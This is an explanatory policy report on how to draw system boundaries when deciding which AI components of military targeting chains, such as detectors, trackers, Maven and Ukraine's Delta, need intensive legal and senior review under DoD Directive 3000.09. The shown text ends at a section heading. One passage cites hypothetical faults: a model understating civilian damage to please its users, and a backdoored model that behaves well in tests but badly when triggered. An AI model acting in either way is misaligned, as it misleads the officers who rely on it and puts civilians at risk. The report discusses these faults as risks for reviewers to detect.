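# Which AI components in military systems need intensive review, and how system boundaries are drawn

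## AI components, weapon systems and the question of what to review

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) at many stages of preparing and carrying out an attack. Some software picks vehicles out of drone video, tracks them across a map, ranks them by importance and proposes a weapon for each. Other software steers a missile through the last seconds of its flight. Some governments put new weapons through legal review and testing before soldiers may use them, and the United States also requires very senior officials to approve certain systems. These checks developed around things that shoot or explode, but much of the newer software does neither. It suggests a target, and a person looks at the suggestion and fires. Should armed forces review this software as they would the weapon?

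Whether an AI program that controls nothing needs intensive review depends on the system boundary, which determines which components count as part of the system under review. Viewed alone, the program seems not to need it. But a modern military system often contains several AI components, pieces of software that each do one task and pass their results to one another.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, cites reporting that US forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the Iran war through the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon program for intelligence and targeting. ARI argues that weapons acting alone are an old worry, and that the urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into a much wider set of military tasks. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09,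 its policy on autonomy in weapons.

### The targeting cycle, and two kinds of system

Militaries describe an attack as a repeating sequence, the targeting cycle. Doctrines differ on the steps. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condense several published versions into four phases:

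1. Commanders set the overall goals of the targeting effort.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up target lists and work out the best means of attacking each one.
3. Forces carry out the mission: they find the person or object and attack.
4. Analysts assess how well the attack worked.

Real operations return to earlier phases, skip ahead and run phases at the same time. Force reaches a target only in the third phase, but the decision to use it can begin in any of the first three, which makes it difficult to draw system boundaries.

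Under US policy, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it can select and engage targets (choose and attack them) by itself after someone has switched it on. Such a system need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). People decide in advance what type of target to attack, and the weapon applies that decision to a particular object they may never have seen.

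A decision-support system gives people information, forecasts or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. It might flag a vehicle in an image, predict where a column of troops will go next, or nominate a target. Some systems do all three, and some do only one.

Blanchard and Bruun write that autonomous weapons "execute" targeting decisions, while decision-support systems "inform" them. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Decision-support systems are already used in the second, third and fourth, where they nominate targets, track them and estimate the damage afterwards. Their use for setting high-level goals is probably still largely aspirational. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts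 on it.

This distinction is useful, but some systems can fall on either side of it. The US Patriot missile system detects and selects targets, and in manual mode an operator decides whether to engage them. In "auto-fire" mode, it engages them without the operator. Its category therefore depends on the setting and the orders in force. Anduril, a US defence company, builds a drone called the Altius that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on what the engineering allows and partly on the choice to let it act alone.

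A label for the whole system can hide what its parts do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, asks anyone who calls a system autonomous or semi-autonomous to specify which of its component functions are autonomous and within what limits.

### A missile battery with six AI components

A hypothetical army unit fires guided missiles from trucks at enemy vehicles. Its parts are fairly ordinary, and six of them use AI.

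| Component | What it produces | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|
| Image detector | Boxes around likely military vehicles in drone video, each with a confidence score | The tracker |
| Tracker | One moving position for each vehicle, fused from video, radar and other sensors | The target-ranking model |
| Target-ranking model | The tracked vehicles in order of priority | The weapon-assignment tool |
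| Weapon-assignment tool | A proposed launcher, munition and firing time for a target | The person who approves strikes |
| Terminal guidance | Steering commands during the last seconds of flight | The munition's own fins |
| Maintenance predictor | A forecast of when the launch vehicle will need repair | The workshop crew |

A person approves each strike between weapon assignment and launch. Without that approval the missile stays on the truck.

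The first four components are decision support. Terminal guidance differs because it acts after launch with no person in between. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it strikes, had this kind of guidance and could keep pursuing a selected target after the data link failed, although operators did most of the flying until the final dive. But a person has already chosen the target, and US policy calls a weapon semi-autonomous when it can engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator selected. The maintenance predictor is also decision support, but it plays no part in choosing targets. Blanchard and Bruun mention maintenance and supply among the many military uses of such software outside targeting.

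So under the US definition, this battery contains no autonomous weapon system. If the assignment tool were connected to the launcher without the approval step, the same software would select and engage vehicles by itself.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical system that does more than the battery's software before a person is involved. It fuses intercepted communications, satellite images and local social media posts, then gives analysts a ranked target list with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian damage for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft or launchers with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only what is already in the area. The system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its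 damage estimate. The authorizing commander, a military lawyer and others still exercise judgment when they weigh the added risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes, but nearly all the information they weigh comes from the software.

### What the reviews check

All software that an army buys gets some testing, or ought to. Intensive review means scrutiny beyond that, and it takes four main forms.

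Legal review determines whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this review of the states that joined the treaty. In senior policy approval, top officials decide whether to accept a particular system and its risks before the armed forces develop or field it. Directive 3000.09 requires this approval for some autonomous weapon systems. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) reported that the directive's last revision added a senior-level oversight group. Operational testing checks whether the system works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Under the US rules that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* summarizes, it also checks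 whether the system breaks off or requests more operator input when it cannot stay within its limits. Safety analysis identifies how a component could fail or interact badly with other components or its users, and checks that the design or procedures keep each resulting hazard acceptably small.

The forms of review depend on one another. A lawyer who reviews the image detector has to understand and rely on test results that others produced. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that legal reviewers need not be technologists but must work closely with them. A difficulty peculiar to AI is that a detector may separate soldiers from civilians very well on the test range while its developers cannot explain how it does so. Buchan warns that such good results may be mostly luck. If the experts cannot satisfy the reviewer, he or she can attach conditions,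 such as defensive use only, or reject the system.

### The cost of drawing the line in the wrong place

If the army draws the boundary around the munition alone, terminal guidance gets intensive review and the other five components get ordinary software testing. Suppose an enemy then alters the look of a school bus so that an AI system mistakes it for a military transport, a trick that Buchan describes. The detector marks the bus, the tracker follows it, the ranking model moves it up the list, and a hurried officer approves the strike. Terminal guidance steers the missile into the bus as designed. Reviewing it again would not reveal the fault, which was in a component that got only ordinary testing because it didn't control anything.

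Rosen and Anderson-Samways list other faults that a tight boundary could let through. A ranking model might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over the ones that matter. A model might play down its estimate of civilian damage because its users seem to want a low figure. Somebody might tamper with a model so that it behaves well in tests but badly when a particular trigger appears in the field. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with advanced AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that they could plausibly carry over to military systems. This doesn't show that they have already caused a wrongful strike, but reviews are meant to look for plausible faults in targeting tools.

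The approving officer might notice the bus, and the case for exempting decision support from intensive review relies heavily on that officer. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) challenges the assumption behind this case, that software which merely assists people is benign. One worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence.

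Almost anything can influence an attack, so influence alone is too broad a test for deciding what to review. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, consider an AI system that assembles sensor data into a picture of the battlefield but recommends nothing. It still affects what a commander thinks, and so might affect what the commander does, but they point out that the same is true of every piece of information a person takes in. A weather forecast could influence an attack, and so could the maintenance predictor, since a truck that has broken down can't launch missiles. If the predictor errs, the likely result is a stranded truck or a wasted spare part, and review by a lawyer or a panel of senior officials seems unlikely to add much.

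Even fairly broad readings of the law do not go this far. Buchan considers software that helps people identify targets to be a means of warfare that needs legal review, but excludes tools that map terrain or help aircraft and ships navigate.

Reviewers are also scarce. More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but as of 2019 fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out legal reviews of new weapons. The true number could be higher because states tend to keep their reviews secret. An AI component takes more of a reviewer's time than a new rifle, since someone has to go through its training data, test results and weak points with the engineers. Blanchard and Bruun see a similar problem in diplomacy, where extending talks on autonomous weapons to cover all decision support would make the discussion either shallow or very slow. Extending intensive legal review to many more AI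 components would have much the same effect.

A wide boundary can be as risky as a narrow one. A reviewer with forty components to assess may approve the image detector after a morning's reading, and the bus is then no safer than if the detector had never been reviewed.

There are three main views on which AI components need intensive review. The narrowest requires it only for systems that select and engage targets, and not for software that only advises a person. A broader view treats software that shapes an attack as part of the weapon, wherever it runs. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a version of this argument for programs that choose targets and direct many drones at once. The third view replaces a single dividing line with levels of review based on how much each component's output influences the outcome, so an image detector might get months of review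 and a maintenance predictor an afternoon.

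## How separate AI outputs combine into an attack

None of the six AI components in the missile battery could carry out an attack alone. The image detector only draws boxes, and the target-ranking model only sorts a list. The battery can attack because each of the first four components passes its output to the next, an arrangement called chaining, and because a person turns the last output into an order to fire. Whether a component needs intensive review depends partly on the output it passes on.

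### One truck on its way through the battery

A drone films a road junction at 10:14. The image detector examines each frame and returns a record containing the corners of a box, the label "military truck", a confidence score of 70%, the time and the camera's position. The record doesn't include who is in the truck or what else is on the road.

The tracker converts the box into map coordinates and looks for other reports of an object near that point. It finds a radar echo and two more video frames, and merges everything into one track with an identity number, a position, a speed and a heading. This step can produce unjustified confidence. Suppose the detector gives the truck 70% in three consecutive frames. If the tracker starts from even odds and treats the frames as independent evidence, it cubes the odds of 7 to 3 and arrives at about 93%. But the frames came from the same camera within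 a second of each other, so anything that made the first one misleading, such as a tarpaulin, probably affected the other two.

The target-ranking model sorts all current tracks by type, speed and distance from friendly troops, and the truck comes third out of forty. The model outputs an order of priority, which in a simple design no longer includes the confidence score. The weapon-assignment tool matches the top few entries with the launchers in range and proposes one missile from launcher 2 at 10:19, aimed at a grid reference. The officer sees this proposal, with whatever images and history the designers chose to attach, and approves it.

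The missile then flies to the area. In the last seconds, terminal guidance compares the missile's camera view with a description of the approved target and adjusts the fins many times a second. Nobody sees those commands before they take effect. Meanwhile, the maintenance predictor reads the launch truck's engine temperature and mileage and sends the workshop a forecast that the gearbox will need repair within 200 kilometres.

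By 10:19 the original 70% has been replaced by a grid reference and a firing time, which look equally certain whether the detector was right or wrong. The truck may also have driven off. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with Security Assistance Group–Ukraine, warns in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that an old coordinate, a weak identification or a bad handoff can send a drone to the wrong place even when the drone works properly.

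### The chain as a graph

A reviewer can draw the battery as a graph. Each component, sensor and person is a node, and each flow of data is an arrow from one node to another. The graph ends at the effector, the thing that does the physical damage, which here means the missile and the launcher that fires it. The battery has three main paths:

- Drone camera → image detector → tracker → target-ranking model → weapon-assignment tool → officer → launcher and missile
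- Missile's camera → terminal guidance → missile's fins
- Launch truck's sensors → maintenance predictor → workshop crew

The officer is a human decision point, a step at which the chain stops unless a person approves. Not every person on a path is a decision point. Andreasen describes American soldiers who carry targets between incompatible systems by voice call, screenshot and spreadsheet, and retype the coordinates by hand. The data would go no further without these soldiers, but they are not decision points because nobody asks them to approve the strike.

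A system can select and engage targets by itself if a path from a sensor to the effector includes the choice of target but no human decision point. In the battery as built, every path from the drone camera goes through the officer's decision. The short path inside the missile has no human decision point, but it opens only after launch, and it includes no choice of target as long as guidance keeps following the vehicle the officer approved. If guidance could switch to a different vehicle, this path alone would make the battery an autonomous weapon system.

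Without the officer, the weapon-assignment tool would send its output directly to the launcher. The battery would then be an autonomous weapon system, even though the first four components' test results would not change.

A smaller change has the same effect. The army could keep the officer but make approval the default, so that the missile launches after thirty seconds unless the officer presses "cancel". The screen looks the same, and on a quiet day the officer might make the same decisions. But if the officer is on the phone, or three proposals arrive at once, the missile launches. The chain no longer needs the officer's approval to continue, so the path is unbroken.

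The graph needs to include the screenshots and spreadsheets that an official diagram will probably leave out. It also needs nodes for software that contains no AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that armed forces have used rule-based decision aids for decades, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A formula like that can pass on a wrong number as easily as a neural network can. An arrow in the graph shows that data can flow, but not how much the data matters to the result.

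### Three tests for choosing what to review

The direct-control test requires intensive review only for components whose output commands the effector, so someone applying it needs to examine only the final connection to the missile or its launcher.

The unbroken-path test requires intensive review of every component whose output can reach the weapon without a person's approval. To apply it, the reviewer traces the component's output forward through the system until it reaches either a person who must approve or the weapon.

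Under the contribution test, a component needs intensive review if its output contributes to an attack in any way, even if a person approves an intermediate step.

| Component | Direct-control test | Unbroken-path test | Contribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | No | Only if approval is removed | Yes |
| Tracker | No | Only if approval is removed | Yes |
| Target-ranking model | No | Only if approval is removed | Yes |
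| Weapon-assignment tool | Only if approval is removed | Only if approval is removed | Yes |
| Terminal guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maintenance predictor | No | No, unless approval is removed and the assignment tool reads its forecasts | Disputed |

While the officer is in place, the direct-control and unbroken-path tests both select only terminal guidance for intensive review. Once the officer is gone, the unbroken-path test selects all four components. The direct-control test adds the weapon-assignment tool, which now commands the launcher, but still leaves out the image detector. Under that test, a detector that never had intensive review could mistake a disguised school bus for a military transport and start a strike that no person checks.

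Another weakness of the direct-control test is that dividing up the software differently can change the result without changing the risk to people on the ground. A contractor could insert a small program between the assignment tool and the launcher just to reformat messages. The test would then cover the small program but not the assignment tool, because only the small program would command the launcher directly. If the contractor instead merged the detector, tracker, ranking model and assignment tool into one program, the test would cover all of it.

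The unbroken-path test doesn't have this problem, but it relies heavily on one officer. It exempts everything upstream of the officer on the assumption that the officer's approval is a real check, and how well people check such outputs is a separate question. The contribution test doesn't need that assumption, but it's hard to decide how remote a contribution must be before it no longer counts.

The maintenance predictor shows why the contribution test is hard to apply. Its forecast goes only to the workshop, so it affects attacks only by helping to keep the trucks running. A more workable reading of the test would count a component only if another component on a path to the effector takes its output as data. The predictor would then be exempt unless someone later fed its forecast into such a component.

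An army might have good reason to let the weapon-assignment tool read the repair forecasts, so that it stops proposing launchers that are about to break down. A false alarm about launcher 2 might then lead the tool to propose launcher 5, which carries a missile with a larger warhead and would cause a bigger blast at the same target. On the workable reading, the contribution test would then cover the repair predictor. If the army also removed the officer, the unbroken-path test would cover the predictor too.

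Real systems are moving in this direction. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Pentagon demonstrations in which users compare the aircraft and other weapons available for a strike by distance, time and fuel, so the state of the equipment already affects the choice. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the same platform combines detections from drone video with logistics and supply-chain data. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the Pentagon's AI chief has found further uses for it in force readiness and budgeting. None of these accounts describes a repair forecast that changes the choice of weapon, but adding that link may take little work once the data are in the same platform.

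### How errors pass from one component to the next

Testing each component alone can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a drone observes 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. Its image detector flags 90% of the real targets (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everything else (its false-positive rate). The detector therefore flags 90 real targets and 99 of the 9,900 other objects, so only about 48% of its flags are right, even though both rates sound good.

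The trouble is that real targets are rare. If *p* is the share of objects that are real targets, *S* the sensitivity and *F* the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = *pS* / (*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Here *p* is 0.01. On a test range with 100 military trucks and 100 civilian ones, *p* would be 0.5, and the same detector would flag 90 military trucks and one civilian truck, so about 99% of its flags would be right. The share of correct flags differs between the range and the field only because the mix of objects is different.

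A second component might be able to remove false targets from the list. Suppose it passes 90% of the real targets that reach it and 10% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the detector's.

| Stage | Real targets | False ones | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects observed | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Passed by a second filter with independent errors | 81 | About 10 | 89% |
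| Passed by a second filter that repeats the detector's mistakes | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The independent filter loses nine more real targets but removes about nine-tenths of the false ones. This is the best argument for chaining, since two mediocre checks can together make a good one. The filter in the last row adds nothing, because it makes the same errors as the detector. Many filters fall between these two. For example, one that passes 90% of the real targets and half of the false ones would bring the share of real targets to about 62%.

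A tester who examines the second filter alone can't tell which row of the table will apply. The tester shows it a fresh set of images, finds that it passes 10% of the false ones and writes a favourable report. But in the battery, the filter gets the 99 objects that have already fooled the detector. If both models were trained on similar pictures, the same paint, shadows and camera angles may fool both. Each component can therefore get a favourable report even if the chain is wrong more often than it is right. To detect this, a tester has to run both components on the same objects and count how often they fail together.

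Components can also start failing together after they have passed their tests. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its targeting software, recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse when the weather changed. It still worked, and the developers quickly improved it. But fog affects every component that depends on the same camera at the same time, so those components are less able to catch one another's errors.

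Separate tests can also miss faults in the handoffs between components. The tracker may report the truck's position correctly, and the missile may fly to that position correctly but arrive five minutes after the truck has left. Each component meets its specification, but the system allows too long a delay between them. Somebody should therefore test the whole chain together, with realistic proportions of targets and civilians, before anyone relies on the separate results. This doesn't require lawyers and senior officials to examine every component individually.

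### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, works on a far larger scale than the battery. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to use AI to identify objects in surveillance footage that analysts had no time to watch. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites, and the number has grown since. The sensor data relevant to targeting includes drone video, several kinds of radar and intercepted signals.

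Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with yellow boxes on the user's screen. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user selects a detected target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the weapons that could strike it. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the first steps in March 2026 with the words "left click, right click, left click". Stanley said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

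Large language models have added another component. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that these models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action. This is useful, but it also gives the detector's mistakes a second way to reach the decision-maker. An officer who sees a yellow box and then reads a written assessment that agrees with it may treat them as two separate pieces of evidence, even though the assessment is based on the same detection.

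People validate labels, choose the target and the weapon, and give the order. The version that Probasco studied also sent each strike request to the chain of command for approval. The system connects to weapons after these steps. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which the software suggested a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they confirmed it, the system sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher.

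As long as firing actually depends on those approvals, the direct-control and unbroken-path tests would exempt Maven's detectors, its ranking algorithm and its language models. The contribution test would cover them all. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official made a similar distinction, calling it "a big deal" and planning to watch whether the Pentagon keeps Maven as a tool that proposes targets for people to review or turns it into a command-and-control platform that does the targeting itself.

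On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. Feinberg wrote that the new status would ensure rigorous testing and evaluation standards and clear accountability, so the change could bring more scrutiny as well as more money. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). From October 1, the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorized personnel at every level.

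It is less clear who answers for the system. The office in charge of Maven is now called the Super Intelligence Office. In late November, Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who was directing the Maven program, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Reviewers would presumably want to know who is in charge so they can request the test results.

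The published figures on speed and staffing are striking:

- In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the main US cell for urgent targets in the Iraq war. The corps did it with roughly 20 people, where the Iraq cell had more than 2,000, according to Probasco.
- Army leaders want such units to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target. Shared evenly among 20 people, that would allow 72 seconds for each.
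- CSIS puts the number of targets that US forces struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before the system.
- Stanley gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war, or about 340 a day, as Harper reported.

These figures measure output, not the share of detections that were wrong or the number of mistakes people caught before a strike. The staffing comparison compares an exercise with a real war, and officials enthusiastic about the system supplied the numbers for Iran. Still, the figures show that a great many decisions now pass through one chain, so a fault in a shared component could recur many times before anyone traces it.

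### Ukraine's Delta

Delta began about a decade ago as a digital map for soldiers in eastern Ukraine and grew into the country's main battlefield-management software. According to the CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy*, it takes in video from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellite images, acoustic-sensor data, electronic-warfare data, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. The paper treats Delta as a leading example of orchestration software, which combines sensor data and assigns tasks to many weapons or drones at once.

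Andreasen's article for the Modern War Institute describes how one detection moves through Delta. An operator watches about thirty live drone feeds in a part of Delta called Vezha, while an AI platform called Avengers scans the connected video. Avengers finds a probable vehicle in another crew's feed, and an alert appears beside that feed. A person looks at the image, classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "howitzer", "car" or "unknown", and then publishes it to a shared map layer. The local commander already has authority to attack in that area, and a strike crew from a different unit may carry out the attack.

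People make two decisions between the camera and the strike, first what the object is and then whether to attack it. The first decision has wide effects because once the object is on the layer, every authorized user sees it at the same time, and analysts, commanders and strike crews can all begin work on it. In a graph of the system, the published record has one arrow going in and dozens coming out. Corrections and wrong labels therefore both spread quickly.

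Delta does guard against the kind of information loss that affected the truck at the junction. Each record can keep the image, the time, the source, earlier observations and the name or handle of the person who reported it. A strike crew can message that person to ask whether the vehicle is still moving. A commander who has doubts can therefore check the evidence, but Andreasen, who wants the US Army to buy Delta, doesn't measure how often commanders do so.

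AI plays a smaller part in the weapons themselves than its publicity suggests. Once a person has selected a target, some drones can track it through the last seconds of flight, which helps when jamming cuts the link. Andreasen writes that experienced pilots often prefer to fly the final attack themselves because they hit more often and can notice when the software has locked onto the wrong feature. Drones that search for, select and attack targets on their own remain uncommon. The direct-control test would cover the tracking in the final seconds but leave out Avengers, even though Avengers often determines which vehicles people examine.

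Ukraine's defence ministry says that Avengers identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. That 70% is a sensitivity, so a reviewer would also need the false-positive rate and some idea of how common real targets are in the footage to work out what share of the alerts are right. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from the same ministry, puts the volume of video at more than 75,000 streams a day. Troops logged over 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, and by October the monthly total had reached 257,264, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026).

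Specialists at Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, verify the strikes from video that troops upload. A hit in these statistics means that the drone reached its designated target, so the count is better evidence about the last step of the chain than about the first. Averre adds that the footage helps AI systems learn what works. This adds an arrow to the graph from the end of the chain back to its beginning. If a wrongly labelled vehicle gets through verification, a later detector could learn the same mistake.

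## The case for reviewing only systems that select and engage targets

In Ukraine's Delta and the Pentagon's Maven, people choose what to attack. Some officials and analysts think that human choice should determine how closely a system is reviewed. They accept that targeting software needs testing, but they would reserve the most senior scrutiny for weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention. The main policy that applies this view is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current version of a directive first issued in 2012.

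The Pentagon's directive has two tiers of review, which people often confuse when they argue about it. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system must pass a legal review and realistic testing, which are both intensive. Only some autonomous systems also need senior review. The policy is therefore broader than the view people cite it to defend, that only systems that select and engage targets need intensive review.

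### Where the directive draws the line

The Pentagon's directive sorts weapon systems by what an operator still has to do after activating them. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system as one designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous because it fires if the operator does nothing. The missile battery with the thirty-second "cancel" button would probably be an operator-supervised system.

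A semi-autonomous system can contain a lot of AI. It may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition in, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. Some "fire and forget" missiles, which lock on after launch, also count as semi-autonomous. Their crews have to use them in a way that makes it likely that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on.

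The term "specific target group" confused people for years before the 2023 revision defined it. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary, Scharre (2023) considers this definition the most significant clarification in the new text. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A missile that chooses which truck to hit is semi-autonomous if the battery's officer approved an attack on the four trucks now parked at the junction, but autonomous if the officer approved an attack on any military truck north of the river.

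### What skips senior review

The directive exempts four groups of weapon systems from senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous systems, unless they also have a mode in which the Pentagon intends them to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised systems that defend staffed bases, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles, and not people.
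3. Operator-supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only equipment.
4. Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by jamming a radar.

The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft, belongs to the second group. An operator normally controls it, but can switch it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can handle. It has shot at Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, defends the exemption in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), arguing that existing checks keep such defensive weapons safe.

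That revision widened the exemptions by letting people supervise an exempt defensive weapon over a network. Previously, they had to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. Breaking Defense points out that if the network fails and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire. That could save lives when an enemy jams communications before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon malfunctions, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

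The third exemption is new, and Scharre points out that it doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". In enemy territory, almost any weapon could count as defending the vehicle that carries it. Kallenborn imagined a robot dog that carries supplies, has a cannon for self-defence and wanders near some enemy tanks. Even if nobody had sought senior approval, it could fire as long as it aimed at the tanks and not at people, although tanks usually have people in them.

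Other systems are exempt from the whole directive, even its testing rules. They include cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. If an AI agent broke into an enemy's power grid and shut it down without human approval, the directive would not apply, even if hospitals lost power. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which matters a good deal for targeting software. It does not define "weapon system" but relies on the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms.

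### Two approvals and a waiver

An autonomous system that fits none of the exemptions needs senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. For the largest programmes, formal development begins at a stage called Milestone B. Research, prototypes and early experiments come before formal development and need no senior approval. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve formal development. Fielding requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition.

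The officials check much the same things each time, but they look at plans and designs in the first round and at evidence in the second.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment over the use of force | A demonstration that the controls, doctrine and training allow this in practice |
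| Limits | A design that keeps attacks within the intended time and area, or else breaks off or asks the operator | Test results under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | A design that makes failures rarer and less harmful, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets | Working safeguards, and monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data inputs and the use |
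| Correction | Test plans that match the harm a mistaken attack could do | Proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly when it misbehaves |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

A working group from ten Pentagon offices tells developers whether their weapon needs senior review and helps prepare the case, but it does not make the decision. An approved system must go through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, targets or mission change substantially. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes senior review as also applying to "covered" semi-autonomous systems. Under the directive's text, that can only mean systems that also have an autonomous mode.

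In principle, exempt systems are still documented. Since 2023, acquisition rules have had to require officials to record why a weapon does not need senior review, before development and again before fielding. Scharre writes that the earlier process had no such requirement, so a weapon could go all the way through without anyone asking whether it needed senior review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgency or put a time limit on the waiver. The 2012 text apparently required the three approving officials to request a waiver together, but now any one of them can. Scharre calls the provision an escape clause from the approval process, though it covers only the senior approvals and leaves the requirements for testing and legal review in place. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the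 2026 budget year also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about every waiver.

### The missile battery under the directive

None of the battery's six AI components would face senior review as long as an officer chooses each target. The other checks they would get depend on how much of the battery counts as the weapon system.

| Component | If the weapon system includes the targeting software | If the weapon system is only the launcher and missile |
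|---|---|---|
| Image detector, tracker, target-ranking model and weapon-assignment tool | The directive's testing and legal review | Outside the directive |
| Terminal guidance | The directive's testing and legal review | The directive's testing and legal review |
| Maintenance predictor | Probably outside the directive | Outside the directive |

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system supports the wider reading, since the functions it lists include identifying, cueing and prioritizing targets, which the first three components do. Officials may find the narrower reading more tempting when the software runs on a server at headquarters, came from a different contractor and serves many kinds of weapon, as Maven does. They could then call it an information system that sends messages to launchers. The directive's wording does not settle which reading is right, so the same image detector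 could get realistic testing against a clever enemy in one programme and an ordinary software check in another.

If the army removed the officer, no exemption would apply to the battery, because it attacks vehicles and does not defend anything. Senior officials would then have to examine how it selects targets, including the image detector and the rest of the chain.

Under the directive an operator has to be a person, so a target that the ranking model picked does not count as operator-selected, and the launcher could not be classed as semi-autonomous. A contractor could not avoid this by arguing that the launcher selects nothing and only obeys a message from separate software. Scharre jokes that nobody needs to worry about "bots controlling bots". In this respect the policy resembles the unbroken-path test, provided that the reviewers look at the whole battery and not just the launcher.

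### The argument for a narrow review

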